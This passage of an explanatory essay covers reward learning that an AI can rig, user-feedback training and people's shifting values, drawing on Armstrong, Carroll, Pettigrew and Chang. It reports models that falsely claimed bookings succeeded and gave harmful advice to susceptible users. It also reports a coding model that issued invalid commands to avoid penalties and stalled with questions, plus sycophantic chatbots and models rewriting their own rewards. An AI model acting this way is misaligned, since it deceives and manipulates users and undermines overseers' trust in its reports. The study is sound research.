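Armstrong and colleagues then trained simulated robots on a version of the problem. The robot starts on a small grid, with money one square to the north, a stethoscope one square to the south, its father one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. Reaching the money earns 10 under the banker function, and reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor function. Each move subtracts 0.1 under both. The first parent the robot visits determines its reward function. If it visits neither, its reward function is the average of the two.

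The researchers stipulated that the mother's answer was correct. They compared this standard robot with a "counterfactual" one, whose reward function was whatever the mother would say, whether or not the robot asked her.

| What the parents will say | What the standard robot does | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's standard | Counterfactual robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (known) | Visits its mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
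| Both "doctor" (known) | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | Asks its father and does what he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Asks its father and does what he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the robot already knew what its mother would say, but it made four extra moves to hear her answer because the learning process counted only answers the robot had heard. In the second, the robot kept a half-share in the banker's reward by not asking, and would have lost it by hearing "doctor". In the third, it went to its father because he was nearer. By the mother's standard, it earned 9.7 or 0.7 when the parents agreed and −0.3 whenever they disagreed, for an overall average of 2.45.

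### Losing under every reward function

The needless visit to the mother reduces the agent's reward by 0.4, whichever reward function is right. Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy "sacrifices reward with certainty" if some other policy is sure to do better under every reward function the agent might learn.

In a simpler case, the child is sure that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", and asking her mother now reduces her reward by 1. Under the banker function, asking her mother gives 9 and asking her father would give 10. Under the doctor function, asking her mother gives 0 and asking her father gives 1. Asking her father is better by 1 under either function. But she asks her mother, because she then ends up with the banker function and gets 9, whereas asking her father would leave her with the doctor function and a reward of 1.

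Armstrong and colleagues proved that a learning process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions makes the agent's best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another in a way that preserves averages. The proof shows how to construct a case like the child's from any riggable process. Suppose actions a and b lead on average to different reward functions. Let the function that a leads to give 1 after a and 2 after b, and let the function that b leads to give −1 after a and 0 after b. The agent earns 1 if it takes a and 0 if it takes b, so it takes a, although b is better by 1 under both functions.

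The theorem does not show that every riggable agent wastes reward. A child who can ask her mother without penalty loses nothing under either reward function. But this depends on how the rewards are set, and a small penalty for asking would be enough to make her lose reward. An agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty under any relabelling.

### Learning what people would have said

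Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. They imagine telling an agent to maximise the reward written in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent can write the message itself, but it gains nothing by doing so if it is told instead to maximise the reward that *would have been* written there had it never been switched on.

In general, the designer chooses a default policy, here called d, and defines

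$$P(R \mid \eta_d, \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid d, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho).$$

In each environment, the agent's reward function is the one it would have learned by following a default policy. Its actual policy does not appear in the formula. The counterfactual robot's default was to walk east until it met its mother, so what she said determined its reward function.

The adviser on condolence letters could aim for what its community would have wanted if the adviser had stayed silent. Persuading readers would then not change the standard. Once the adviser has spoken, though, nobody can observe what the community would have wanted otherwise. Its designers might survey people who have never used it, but some of them will have heard its views from friends.

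The choice of default can decide the outcome. If the robot's default had been to walk west, its father's answer would have set the standard. The needless visit to its mother would then have earned −0.5 instead of 9.5, and the robot that went to its father in the third case would have acted correctly. Suppose acceptance of chatbot letters is again 0.2 + 0.5p, and the majority view determines the adviser's reward function. A default of publishing 0.2 leads to 30 per cent acceptance and a default of 0.8 leads to 60 per cent, so the two defaults give the adviser opposite goals.

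The repair also excludes good influence. The adviser might discover that bereaved people feel cheated when they learn that a chatbot wrote to them, and change many people's minds by telling the community. It would still have to aim at what people would have thought without this information, because the definition treats giving people a reason the same as flattering them. The designers could choose a default under which the adviser reports such facts. But they would then have to decide in advance which ways of changing people's minds are legitimate, which is a moral question whose answer they may need to learn.

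Designers would also have little chance to correct a mistake. Armstrong and colleagues say that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. An agent that can influence those people may also influence the changes they make. Designers therefore have to settle a lot beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to change.

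### Whether there is a true reward to learn

Stuart Armstrong doubts that most of these procedures estimate anything. In *Learning values, or defining them?* he compares two questions. The first is whether a teapot is floating between the orbits of Earth and Mars, which has a definite answer even though nobody has searched well enough to be sure of it. The second is who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which the referee allowed a goal that Diego Maradona had scored with his hand, and Argentina went through. Everyone knows the relevant facts, but whether Argentina properly won depends on what one means by winning.

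Researchers often write as if people have a true reward function R and the researchers' procedure P is a way of finding it. Armstrong thinks P usually defines human values instead. When P has a fault, someone who believes in R will try to make P converge on R. Armstrong thinks they should ask whether P is a good definition, even if moral realists are right, because nobody has yet defined the true R satisfactorily and it is very hard to make a procedure converge on something undefined.

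A realist can answer that people built better thermometers long before they had a good definition of temperature. They could check one thermometer against another, and reading a thermometer barely affected the temperature of the room. A reward learner may lack both advantages. The child's two parents may disagree, and the adviser may have taught its readers the answers they give. The realist therefore needs evidence about right and wrong that the learner can't alter by talking to people, such as an argument that anyone can check.

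Armstrong's distinction also shows that the counterfactual repair solves only part of the problem. As with the teapot, there is a fact about what the mother would have said, and the child cannot change it. But making the process uninfluenceable does not settle whether her word should decide the child's career.

### Training on users' approval

Companies now train language models partly on signs of approval from the people who use them. Whether such training is riggable depends on what the approval is for. If the goal is to collect thumbs-ups, the reward function never changes, so the process is trivially uninfluenceable. If thumbs-ups are meant as evidence of what users value, a model that can change users' values may be able to rig the process. The model could behave identically in both cases. Armstrong and colleagues note that knowing the combined reward the agent maximises is not enough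 to tell whether a process is riggable.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from users simulated by other language models. After each round, training made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. In a therapy setting, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. In a booking setting where its booking tool always failed, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

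Most of this behaviour exploited what users already wanted or couldn't see. But the booking model sometimes tried to change what the user wanted, for example by asking whether a trip was worth making in such bad weather. Like the child who asks her mother, it did better if the person settled on a goal that was easier to satisfy. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data could stop the model from lying about bookings, but the model then more often talked users out of booking, which was harder to detect.

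In the therapy setting, the model learned to pick out users who would reward harmful advice, even when they were only 2 per cent of all users. It treated everyone else properly, and its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not get worse. Mixing in conventional safety data did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when the safety data made up three quarters of the training data. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Asking such a model to explain its moral advice would therefore be a poor way to check that advice.

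The users were simulated, and the training looked only one or two turns ahead. In one of the four settings, users take a harmful action and then feel pleased with it, which Williams and colleagues describe as unrealistic. They argue that the results still matter if even a few real users give feedback that rewards harm.

The following year, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provided evidence from real users. The researchers trained versions of Meta's chatbot to attract heart reactions, which users attach to about one message in a thousand. They trained a separate model to predict which replies would get a heart, and added its prediction to the chatbot's reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

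| Weight on hearts in training | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often add a heart when they end a conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The version with the highest weight learned to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes several turns in a row. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Random assignment provides good evidence that the training caused the increase, but Han and colleagues did not measure whether the chatbot changed what anyone valued. Hearts also remained rare, rising from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages.

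In the last few weeks before a release, a trial like this may be a company's main evidence of how users respond to the new version, and it can mislead. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive acts, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was one of several changes that together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, partly because users in a small trial liked it. The company's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

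The gap between learning and acting can now be just hours. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, retrains its coding model on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. (Daily Dose of DS, a data science site, dates their post to March 2026.) The company at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid a bad score. It also learned to put off risky changes to the code by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

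These tricks resemble the robot's avoidance of the word "doctor", because the model's own actions controlled which evidence counted against it. Cursor stopped both tricks by changing how it calculated the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users, who have work to finish and will notice if it goes badly. That is plausible for programmers, who can see whether their code runs. But if an adviser changes a reader's standards for condolence letters, she may see nothing wrong with its advice, because the advice meets her new standards.

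Some training has to follow people whose wishes change. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), researchers reversed the writing style that users preferred, and further training on interactions made the model switch to the new style. The same training would have followed the new preference just as readily if the model, rather than the researchers, had caused the change.

Records of ordinary use suggest that training a moral adviser on users' approval might push it towards replies that undermine their judgment. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, lead her to hand over moral judgments, or have her act against her own values. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common severe type, found in fewer than one conversation in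 a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got more thumbs-ups than average. A model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes chose the reply with more of this potential.

This evidence is observational, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that many people may simply like to defer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise warns that training on human feedback may reward manipulation, but finds little evidence about how much more manipulative AI systems will become. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes an experiment on cruder tampering. Language models rewrote their own reward functions in less than 1 per cent of cases, after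 a training sequence that may never arise naturally.

Some of the Claude users later regretted sending personal messages that the chatbot had written for them, saying the words weren't really theirs. A company that collects ratings only during the conversation would record the users' initial approval but not their regret.

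## Which of a person's changing values should set the standard

The people who regretted sending a chatbot's messages had approved of the messages when they sent them. A learner inferring what they value therefore has two conflicting judgments from the same people. The later judgment is not necessarily the one that should count, because people sometimes regret good decisions, and a persuasive chatbot could talk someone out of regretting a bad one.

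*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. For an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction, the best strategy might be to soothe her worries about her health. She would then eat badly and feel content, though she might have been horrified by this when she first asked for help.

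Carroll and colleagues assume that the assistant already knows how Alice would judge everything at every stage, and what would make her change. The assistant has nothing left to learn, so the problem of riggable learning doesn't arise, but it still has to decide which of Alice's judgments to serve.

### A reward function that changes with the person

The standard model of an agent that acts step by step is the Markov decision process. When the agent takes an action a in state s, the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on s and a. A fixed reward function R scores each step. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total score over a horizon of H steps.

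A *dynamic-reward* Markov decision process adds an evaluator, θ. In performative prediction θ stood for the learner's answer, but here it stands for the person's current outlook, including her values, beliefs and moods. The agent's action can now change the person as well as the world, so the rule for what happens next is

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

Each evaluator has its own reward function, R<sub>θ</sub>, which can score any step, including those that occur while the person has a different outlook. For example, Alice can have a view today about what the assistant should do next year, when she may no longer care about her health.

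A problem is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every evaluator that could arise. In symbols, there is no policy π such that

$$\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta,$$

where Θ is the set of evaluators the person could come to have.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob initially dislikes conspiracy theories. In each round, an AI system can either show him some or do nothing. Showing him some makes him a believer or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. Bob scores these actions very differently depending on which outlook he has.

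| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob the sceptic | 10 | −100 |
| Bob the believer | −100 | 100 |

The sceptic wants the system never to show him this material, even if he became a believer, while the believer always wants to see it, even if he stopped believing. No policy is best for both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

Recommender systems often learn from clicks, which record what a user likes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call the corresponding objective real-time reward. It lets whoever Bob is at the start of each round score that round:

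$$U_{RT} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories in every round, it gets −100 in the first round and 100 in each later one. If it does nothing, it gets 10 in each round. Over two rounds, converting him gets a total of 0 and leaving him alone gets 20. Over three rounds the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100. With three or more rounds, a system that maximises the sum of Bob's approval at each moment will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

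If Bob could replace −100 with a score low enough to outweigh all the later gains, on the grounds that he really hates the prospect, the believer could exaggerate in the same way, and the two would keep outbidding each other. Adding their scores makes sense only if a point means the same to both of them, and philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons are possible.

Real-time reward can favor influencing a person even when his original and altered evaluators both score doing nothing higher. In another example, the original evaluator gives 5 if the system does nothing and 0 if it influences him, while the altered evaluator gives 25 and 20. Over ten rounds, doing nothing earns 50, but influencing him in every round except the last earns 185, because the altered evaluator scores both actions higher. Like the child who lost a point by asking her mother, the system chooses what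 is worse by either standard so that a more generous one will apply.

### Derek and the poetry

A possibly safer option is to fix the standard at the start by scoring every step according to the person's initial outlook, θ<sub>0</sub>. Carroll and colleagues test this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he will dislike it and score each step −10.

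An assistant that serves Derek's original values will make him a poet and keep encouraging him for as long as it runs. If a step is a month, ten years of this total about −1,200 by the values he holds while living through them. Using a fixed standard didn't keep Derek's values fixed either. The assistant changed them by giving him the life he wanted, because living that life makes him dislike it.

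If Bob is already a believer when the system starts, he has the opposite problem. The system will keep him a believer, and would convert him again if he returned to his old outlook. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging those patterns when he might otherwise have begun to question them. Asking him from time to time what he wants may not help, because the chatbot may already have shaped what he wants.

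### Long and short horizons

A longer horizon made converting Bob worthwhile, and Carroll and colleagues prove that this happens quite generally. Their theorem covers finite problems without chance, in which a person has two possible evaluators and can't go back once the system has influenced her. Let $\bar r$ be the average real-time reward per step in the very long run. Suppose that some policy π does better after the influence than any policy could do without it:

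$$\bar r(\pi, \text{after influence}) - \max_{\pi'} \bar r(\pi', \text{no influence}) > \epsilon,$$

where ε is greater than zero. Then for every sufficiently long horizon, all the policies that maximise real-time reward influence the person.

For example, influencing someone might cost 500 points, after which she gives 11 points a day instead of 10. The system comes out ahead once its horizon is longer than 500 days. The proof works because any fixed cost shrinks to nothing when the system averages it over enough steps. (Bob falls outside the theorem because he can go back to being a sceptic, but the arithmetic is much the same.)

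Making systems short-sighted, as this suggests, would lead them to choose clickbait every time. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the user trust the recommendations less afterwards, and a system that looks only one step ahead doesn't account for that loss. A longer horizon lets the system include it. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

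A medium-length horizon isn't reliably safe either. In one of their constructed cases, leaving a person alone gives a reward of 1 in every round. Influencing her gives −10 in each of the first two rounds, then 9 in the third, falling by 1 each round after that. The system does best to leave her alone if its horizon is 5 rounds or fewer, to influence her if it is 6 to 15, and to leave her alone again if it is 16 or more.

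It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016 YouTube picked each video separately, but based its choice on predicted viewing time over the whole session. If a company keeps retraining such a system on the results of its own choices, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system will converge on the policy that a long-horizon planner would have chosen, even though it makes each choice separately.

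### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose evaluation counts. The table shows which policy each favours for Bob, who starts as a sceptic and faces at least three rounds, and for Derek, who starts with his ambition.

| Objective | Evaluator it trusts | Bob | Derek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Rewards making people easier to please |
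| Final | The person at the end | Converts him | Makes him a poet until the last step | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Can lock in old values or make someone miserable |
| Natural-shift | Whoever the person would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Gives up on improving the person's values |
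| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, if his outlook develops as it would have anyway | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | The person now, one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Chooses clickbait and cannot plan |
| Privileged | One evaluator that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Someone has to know which to pick |
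| ParetoUD | Every evaluator that could arise | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | One objection can block everything |

Final reward produces the strangest policy. The assistant encourages Derek to keep writing poetry until the last step, then stops. His old ambition seems to return at that point, so he approves of all the years he disliked as a poet.

Common training methods resemble some of these objectives. When companies train a language model on human ratings, a rater judges each reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled her. This is close to final reward if each word counts as a step, and closer to myopic reward if each reply counts as one. Carroll and colleagues warn that these matches depend on strong simplifications, such as assuming that the system can tell a person's outlook from what it observes.

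The natural-shift objective resembles the counterfactual repair for riggable learning, because both take their standard from what would have happened without the agent. But the objective leaves a gap, because an assistant with no influence over the standard can still change the person. Without the assistant, Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet, so the objective scores his life by that ambition and the assistant pushes him into poetry.

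ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy is unambiguously desirable (UD) if every evaluator likes it at least as much as it likes the policy of doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta.$$

EU<sub>θ</sub> is the expected total score according to evaluator θ, and π<sub>noop</sub> is inaction. Among the policies that pass, the system picks a Pareto-efficient one, meaning that it can't be improved for any evaluator without making it worse for another.

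This rule does allow some influence. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an assistant could persuade Taylor to do either. The future cook would prefer cooking and the future teacher would prefer teaching, but both, like the undecided Taylor, think staying stuck is worst. The assistant may therefore encourage either career. ParetoUD doesn't determine which, and it may matter that Taylor makes the choice rather than the assistant.

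The rule also depends on what counts as doing nothing, which is unclear for a recommender because it has to recommend something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat recommending ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Putting the person into the state

A programmer may object that none of this requires a new framework. A state can contain anything that matters, so she could add Bob's outlook to the state and use a single reward function that depends on the enlarged state.

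This lets the system again predict what each action will lead to and how Bob will react. But the programmer still has to choose one number for showing conspiracy theories to Bob the believer. She can use the believer's own 100, which means choosing real-time reward, or the sceptic's −100, which privileges the sceptic.

Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary Markov decision process can express any objective that scores whole histories, if necessary by including the entire history in the state. Because this works equally well for every such objective, it can't help a programmer choose one.

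They also doubt that any general formula could make the choice. Diana is lying on the sofa, tired and scrolling through bad news, and an AI trainer could nudge her to work out. While tired, she gives 10 to being left alone and −100 to the nudge. Once she has energy, she gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to the nudge, and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and at least some of them would want it to nudge Diana. A formula that uses only the scores and the transitions must treat both cases alike.

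Someone could reply that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but they doubt that designers could ever collect everything relevant. A designer can write special rules for Bob and Diana, but not for a social network, where every recommendation may affect someone's hobbies, travel plans or politics.

Bob enjoys the material because he wrongly thinks it is true, which probably explains much of our reaction to him. Carroll and colleagues mention that a designer could have the system score each step by what a person would think of it if his beliefs were correct. That might settle Bob's case, provided the designer knows which beliefs are correct, but it wouldn't settle Derek's. Derek never made a mistake about poetry, and he wanted to be a poet whether or not it made him happy.

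### Parfit and Pettigrew on choosing for changing selves

Philosophers discussed this problem long before AI assistants existed. According to Carroll and colleagues, Parfit considered whether a person could evaluate her life as a whole, from no particular point in time. He thought that in practice she could not, because she makes every evaluation at a particular time.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit discusses a "present-aim theory", on which people should act on the aims they have now, without giving special weight to aims they will have later. Carroll and colleagues compare this to initial reward, perhaps with the assistant replanning at every step from the person's current outlook. With replanning, the assistant would make Derek a poet, let him give it up as soon as he disliked it, and start again if his ambition came back, which is an awkward result. Parfit also describes a "self-interest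 theory", on which a person should do what is best for her in the long run even against her present wishes, but the theory doesn't settle whose judgment decides what is best.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew describes spending a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child. His values at the time might favour staying child-free, while those he would have as a parent might favour parenthood. He concluded that he should think of himself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. His book *Choosing for Changing Selves* develops this idea into a theory of rational choice, which Carroll and colleagues summarise as using a weighted average of the selves' utilities.

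If the system gives Bob the believer a weight of w and Bob the sceptic 1 − w, then in each round showing conspiracy theories scores −100 + 200w and doing nothing scores 10 − 110w. Showing them scores higher if w is above 11/31, or about 0.35, so with equal weights the system converts Bob. If the system weighted each self in proportion to how long it lasts, it could raise the believer's weight by converting Bob early.

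Carroll and colleagues think that Pettigrew has made real progress, but they raise two difficulties. A person who reassesses the weights at each decision may make plans that she later abandons. The sceptic's −100 may also already include his view of how little the believer's happiness should count, and giving the believer a low weight would then count that view twice. L. A. Paul and Agnes Callard reject the project altogether, arguing that nobody has a rational basis for a decision that will change who she is.

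Pettigrew was writing about someone who chooses for himself. An assistant that changes another person also needs some right to do so. The closest discussion of that right is about nudges, the small changes by which governments and companies steer people's choices. One test is whether the person judges afterwards that the nudge was legitimate, and Bob's conversion passes it easily. Pettigrew discusses an objection by Paul and Cass Sunstein that this test often goes wrong when a nudge changes someone's values, because she may approve only because of the change.

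According to Carroll and colleagues, Pettigrew's alternative requires the person to approve of the nudge both before and after it. They regard unambiguous desirability as a generalisation of this condition to long sequences of actions. But Pettigrew consults a person's overall judgment, which already gives some weight to her other selves, so the rest can outvote one dissatisfied self. ParetoUD gives every self a veto, which protects Bob but also stops the trainer from ever nudging Diana.

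### Which changes to respect

Since the scores don't separate Bob from Diana, several researchers have looked at how a person's values came to change. *Moral Change or Noise?* distinguishes legitimate changes, which a system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. If someone's later decisions differ because she has thought the matter through, they reflect well-formed preferences and deserve more weight. If they differ because she has stopped considering some of the information she has, her earlier decisions may be the better guide. A system could give recent answers more weight after a legitimate change, but should use methods that tolerate noise if her answers merely fluctuate.

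This is a sensible way to read a series of decisions, but it assumes that careful deliberation gives a decision authority. A believer in conspiracy theories may spend far more hours thinking about them than a sceptic does. An assistant could also influence how someone deliberates.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on dynamic-reward processes but aim to control how AI systems change people's preferences rather than to satisfy those preferences. They want people's values to develop in ways that are coherent, grounded in evidence, endorsed on reflection and protected from manipulation. They also divide preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to abstract values.

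The layers help with Diana, because her wish to stay on the sofa is a passing want, while her wish to exercise may belong to the kind of person she means to be. The trainer could reasonably side with her wish to exercise. The layers help less with Derek, whose ambition is part of his identity. An assistant that always served the deeper layer would keep him at his desk however unhappy he became.

Kanwal and Tran also review evidence that asking people what they want can change the answer. People favour a medical treatment more when doctors describe it by the chance of survival than by the equivalent chance of death, and their preferences can vary depending on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or price them. Carroll and colleagues' assistant knew every evaluator from the outset, but a real assistant would have to ask people what they want, and the wording of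 its questions could affect which evaluator it found.

Another point in their review is a problem for any rule that defers to people's existing values. They cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that inequality shapes preferences about work, care and obedience. For example, a woman who has learned to think that her career matters less than her husband's might object when an assistant encourages her to ask for a promotion. Under ParetoUD, her present outlook could block the encouragement, even if she would later be grateful for it. The natural-shift objective would also favor her present outlook if she would have kept it without the assistant. To override her, the assistant would have to judge that her outlook is distorted, and someone who wanted to manipulate her would claim the same.

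Carroll and colleagues suggest that their framework could also describe a society, with θ standing for its aggregated preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up the question for a population, and examines how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, the pattern of social ties and the differences between people. Choosing the evaluator is harder for a society in one respect, because its members change. Bob the sceptic and Bob the believer are the same man, and he bears the results either way. But if an adviser on condolence letters gradually changes what a town accepts, the people who approve at the end may include many who weren't there at the start, and some who objected will have died.

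### Whether acceptable is good enough

Carroll and colleagues suggest that there may be no definitive answer to what an AI system should optimise when preferences change. Their evidence partly supports this. They tested eight objectives on a handful of small invented cases, and found that each one either allows influence that seems wrong or forbids nearly everything. The comparison of Bob with Diana is more general, because it applies to any formula that uses only scores and transitions. It shows that such a formula needs more information, but it doesn't show whether a correct answer exists for someone who has that information.

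Realists about value will say that a person may be wrong about what is good for him. Those who think a person's good depends on his own values have a harder time, because they must first say which of his changing values set the standard.

In the meantime, Carroll and colleagues hope for trade-offs that people find acceptable. They note that people generally manage to help one another without a theory of changing selves, and that committees still vote despite theorems showing that no voting rule has every desirable property. They are partly right. A friend who has promised to keep Alice away from fast food can usually tell whether Alice has changed her mind or is just having a bad day, and the harm is small if the friend is wrong.

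An AI assistant differs from a friend because its training can search through thousands of ways of talking to Alice for the one that leaves her most satisfied. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that companies have commercial reasons to influence people, which their examples leave out. In the Hong Kong study, five minutes with a chatbot moved participants' moral judgments considerably, so what people find acceptable is itself open to influence.

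Alice made her original request because she expected to want fast food, so it gave her assistant useful information, partly about which of her later wishes should count. Carroll and colleagues note that their framework can represent such preferences only indirectly, through the scores people give to particular actions, and they suggest letting evaluators score the change from one outlook to another. Bob could then object to becoming a believer, and Diana could ask the trainer to ignore her when she is tired. Alice would still need some way to take her request back, and the assistant would have to recognise when she meant it.

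## Values that may be made by choosing

Carroll and colleagues' imaginary assistant knew how every possible version of Alice would judge her life. Even that might not be enough, because some of a person's values may not exist, and so could not be known, until she chooses.

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to decide whether to join the Free French against the Nazis or stay at home to look after his elderly mother. Wang (2025) uses the case in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* to separate two kinds of difficulty. The student may not know how much use he would be as a soldier, or how unhappy his mother would be without him. But even if he knew both exactly, he might find neither choice better than the other. A moral learner with perfect data could end up in the same position.

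### Neither better, worse nor equal

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that in such cases there is often no hidden answer. In *Hard Choices* (2017) she starts with dessert. You taste lemon sorbet and apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. If they were equally good, any improvement to the pie would make it the better of the two. You add whipped cream, which does improve the pie, and you still don't prefer it to the sorbet. In general:

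1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good, because if they were, A+ would be better than B too.

Sorbet and pie might still be impossible to compare. Chang thinks they are comparable, since a thimbleful of sorbet is plainly worse than a generous slice of pie. She concludes that an ordinary bowl and an ordinary slice are "on a par". Unlike equally good options, options on a par differ in value, but the difference favours neither, as when two very different essays both deserve a B.

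Some philosophers reply that one option is always better unless the two are equal, and that we sometimes can't tell which is true. Chang answers that you have authority over what tastes better to you right now. That is convincing about dessert, but nobody has the same authority over whether law or philosophy would be the better career for them. For careers, Chang relies on practical certainty, which is enough confidence to act on. You may be practically certain that you turned off the kitchen lights, and she thinks you can be practically certain that neither of two careers is better and that they aren't equal. This certainty is harder to reach when more is at stake, so the case for parity is weaker for the choices that matter most. If Chang is wrong about those choices, a learner should keep looking for evidence about which option is better.

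### Commitment

Suppose a woman's reasons for becoming a philosopher and for becoming a lawyer are on a par. Philosophy offers intellectual excitement and law offers security. Chang calls these given reasons, because they do not come from the woman's will. The woman can commit to excitement, which Chang describes as putting her very self behind it. According to Chang, this commitment creates a new, will-based reason, and the woman may then have most reason to be a philosopher. Someone else in her position could commit to security and have most reason to be a lawyer, and neither would be mistaken.

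She could also drift into law because it is the easiest path or because it would please her parents. Chang counts drifting as rational too, since it doesn't go against any of her given reasons.

Like Korsgaard, Chang has to explain why a member of the Mafia can't will himself a good reason to murder. She answers that will-based reasons arise only when given reasons are on a par, and the reasons for and against murder are not. Similarly, committing to efficiency couldn't make it right to deceive a widow about who wrote a condolence letter. But if a plain letter and a more polished one, openly written with a chatbot's help, were on a par, a neighbour could create a reason to send the plain one by committing to plainness.

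Chang accepts the realist's account of promises, on which the principle was true all along, but rejects it for commitments. She argues in three steps:

1. Committing is more than wanting, believing or planning. It involves willing something to be a reason.
2. Willing something to be a reason presupposes that one can succeed, much as stipulating what a word means presupposes that one can give it that meaning.
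3. It is implausible that some principle independent of the will gives people a reason on condition that they do something which presupposes that they can create reasons themselves.

In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang grants that such a power seems mysterious. She argues that social practices, principles, interests and values can't explain the freedom it gives us.

The third step is the easiest to resist. A principle could require people to honour their commitments when nothing else decides the matter, even if they misunderstand where the resulting reason comes from. A realist who accepts this principle can keep Chang's examples and treat a commitment as one more circumstance. Chang's account and the realist's have much the same implication for a learner, because on both of them the right answer for this woman depends on whether she has committed, and further facts about law and philosophy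 would not settle that answer.

### Experiences and aspirations

L. A. Paul focuses on changes that come after a choice. In *Transformative Choices*, Chang (2015) explains Paul's view that some experiences teach a person something she could not have learned any other way. Paul's main example is having a child. A woman who has never had one can't know what it will be like for her, so she can't assign it a value beforehand, and the experience may also change her preferences. Paul suggests she could instead ask whether she wants to find out what it is like.

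Chang doubts that many experiences are so hard to imagine. She also distinguishes being changed by an event from being changed by a choice. A pill that scrambled someone's brain would change who he was even if he hadn't chosen to take it. A plastic surgeon who gives up her wealth to volunteer in a war zone may be changed by the choice itself, before she gets there.

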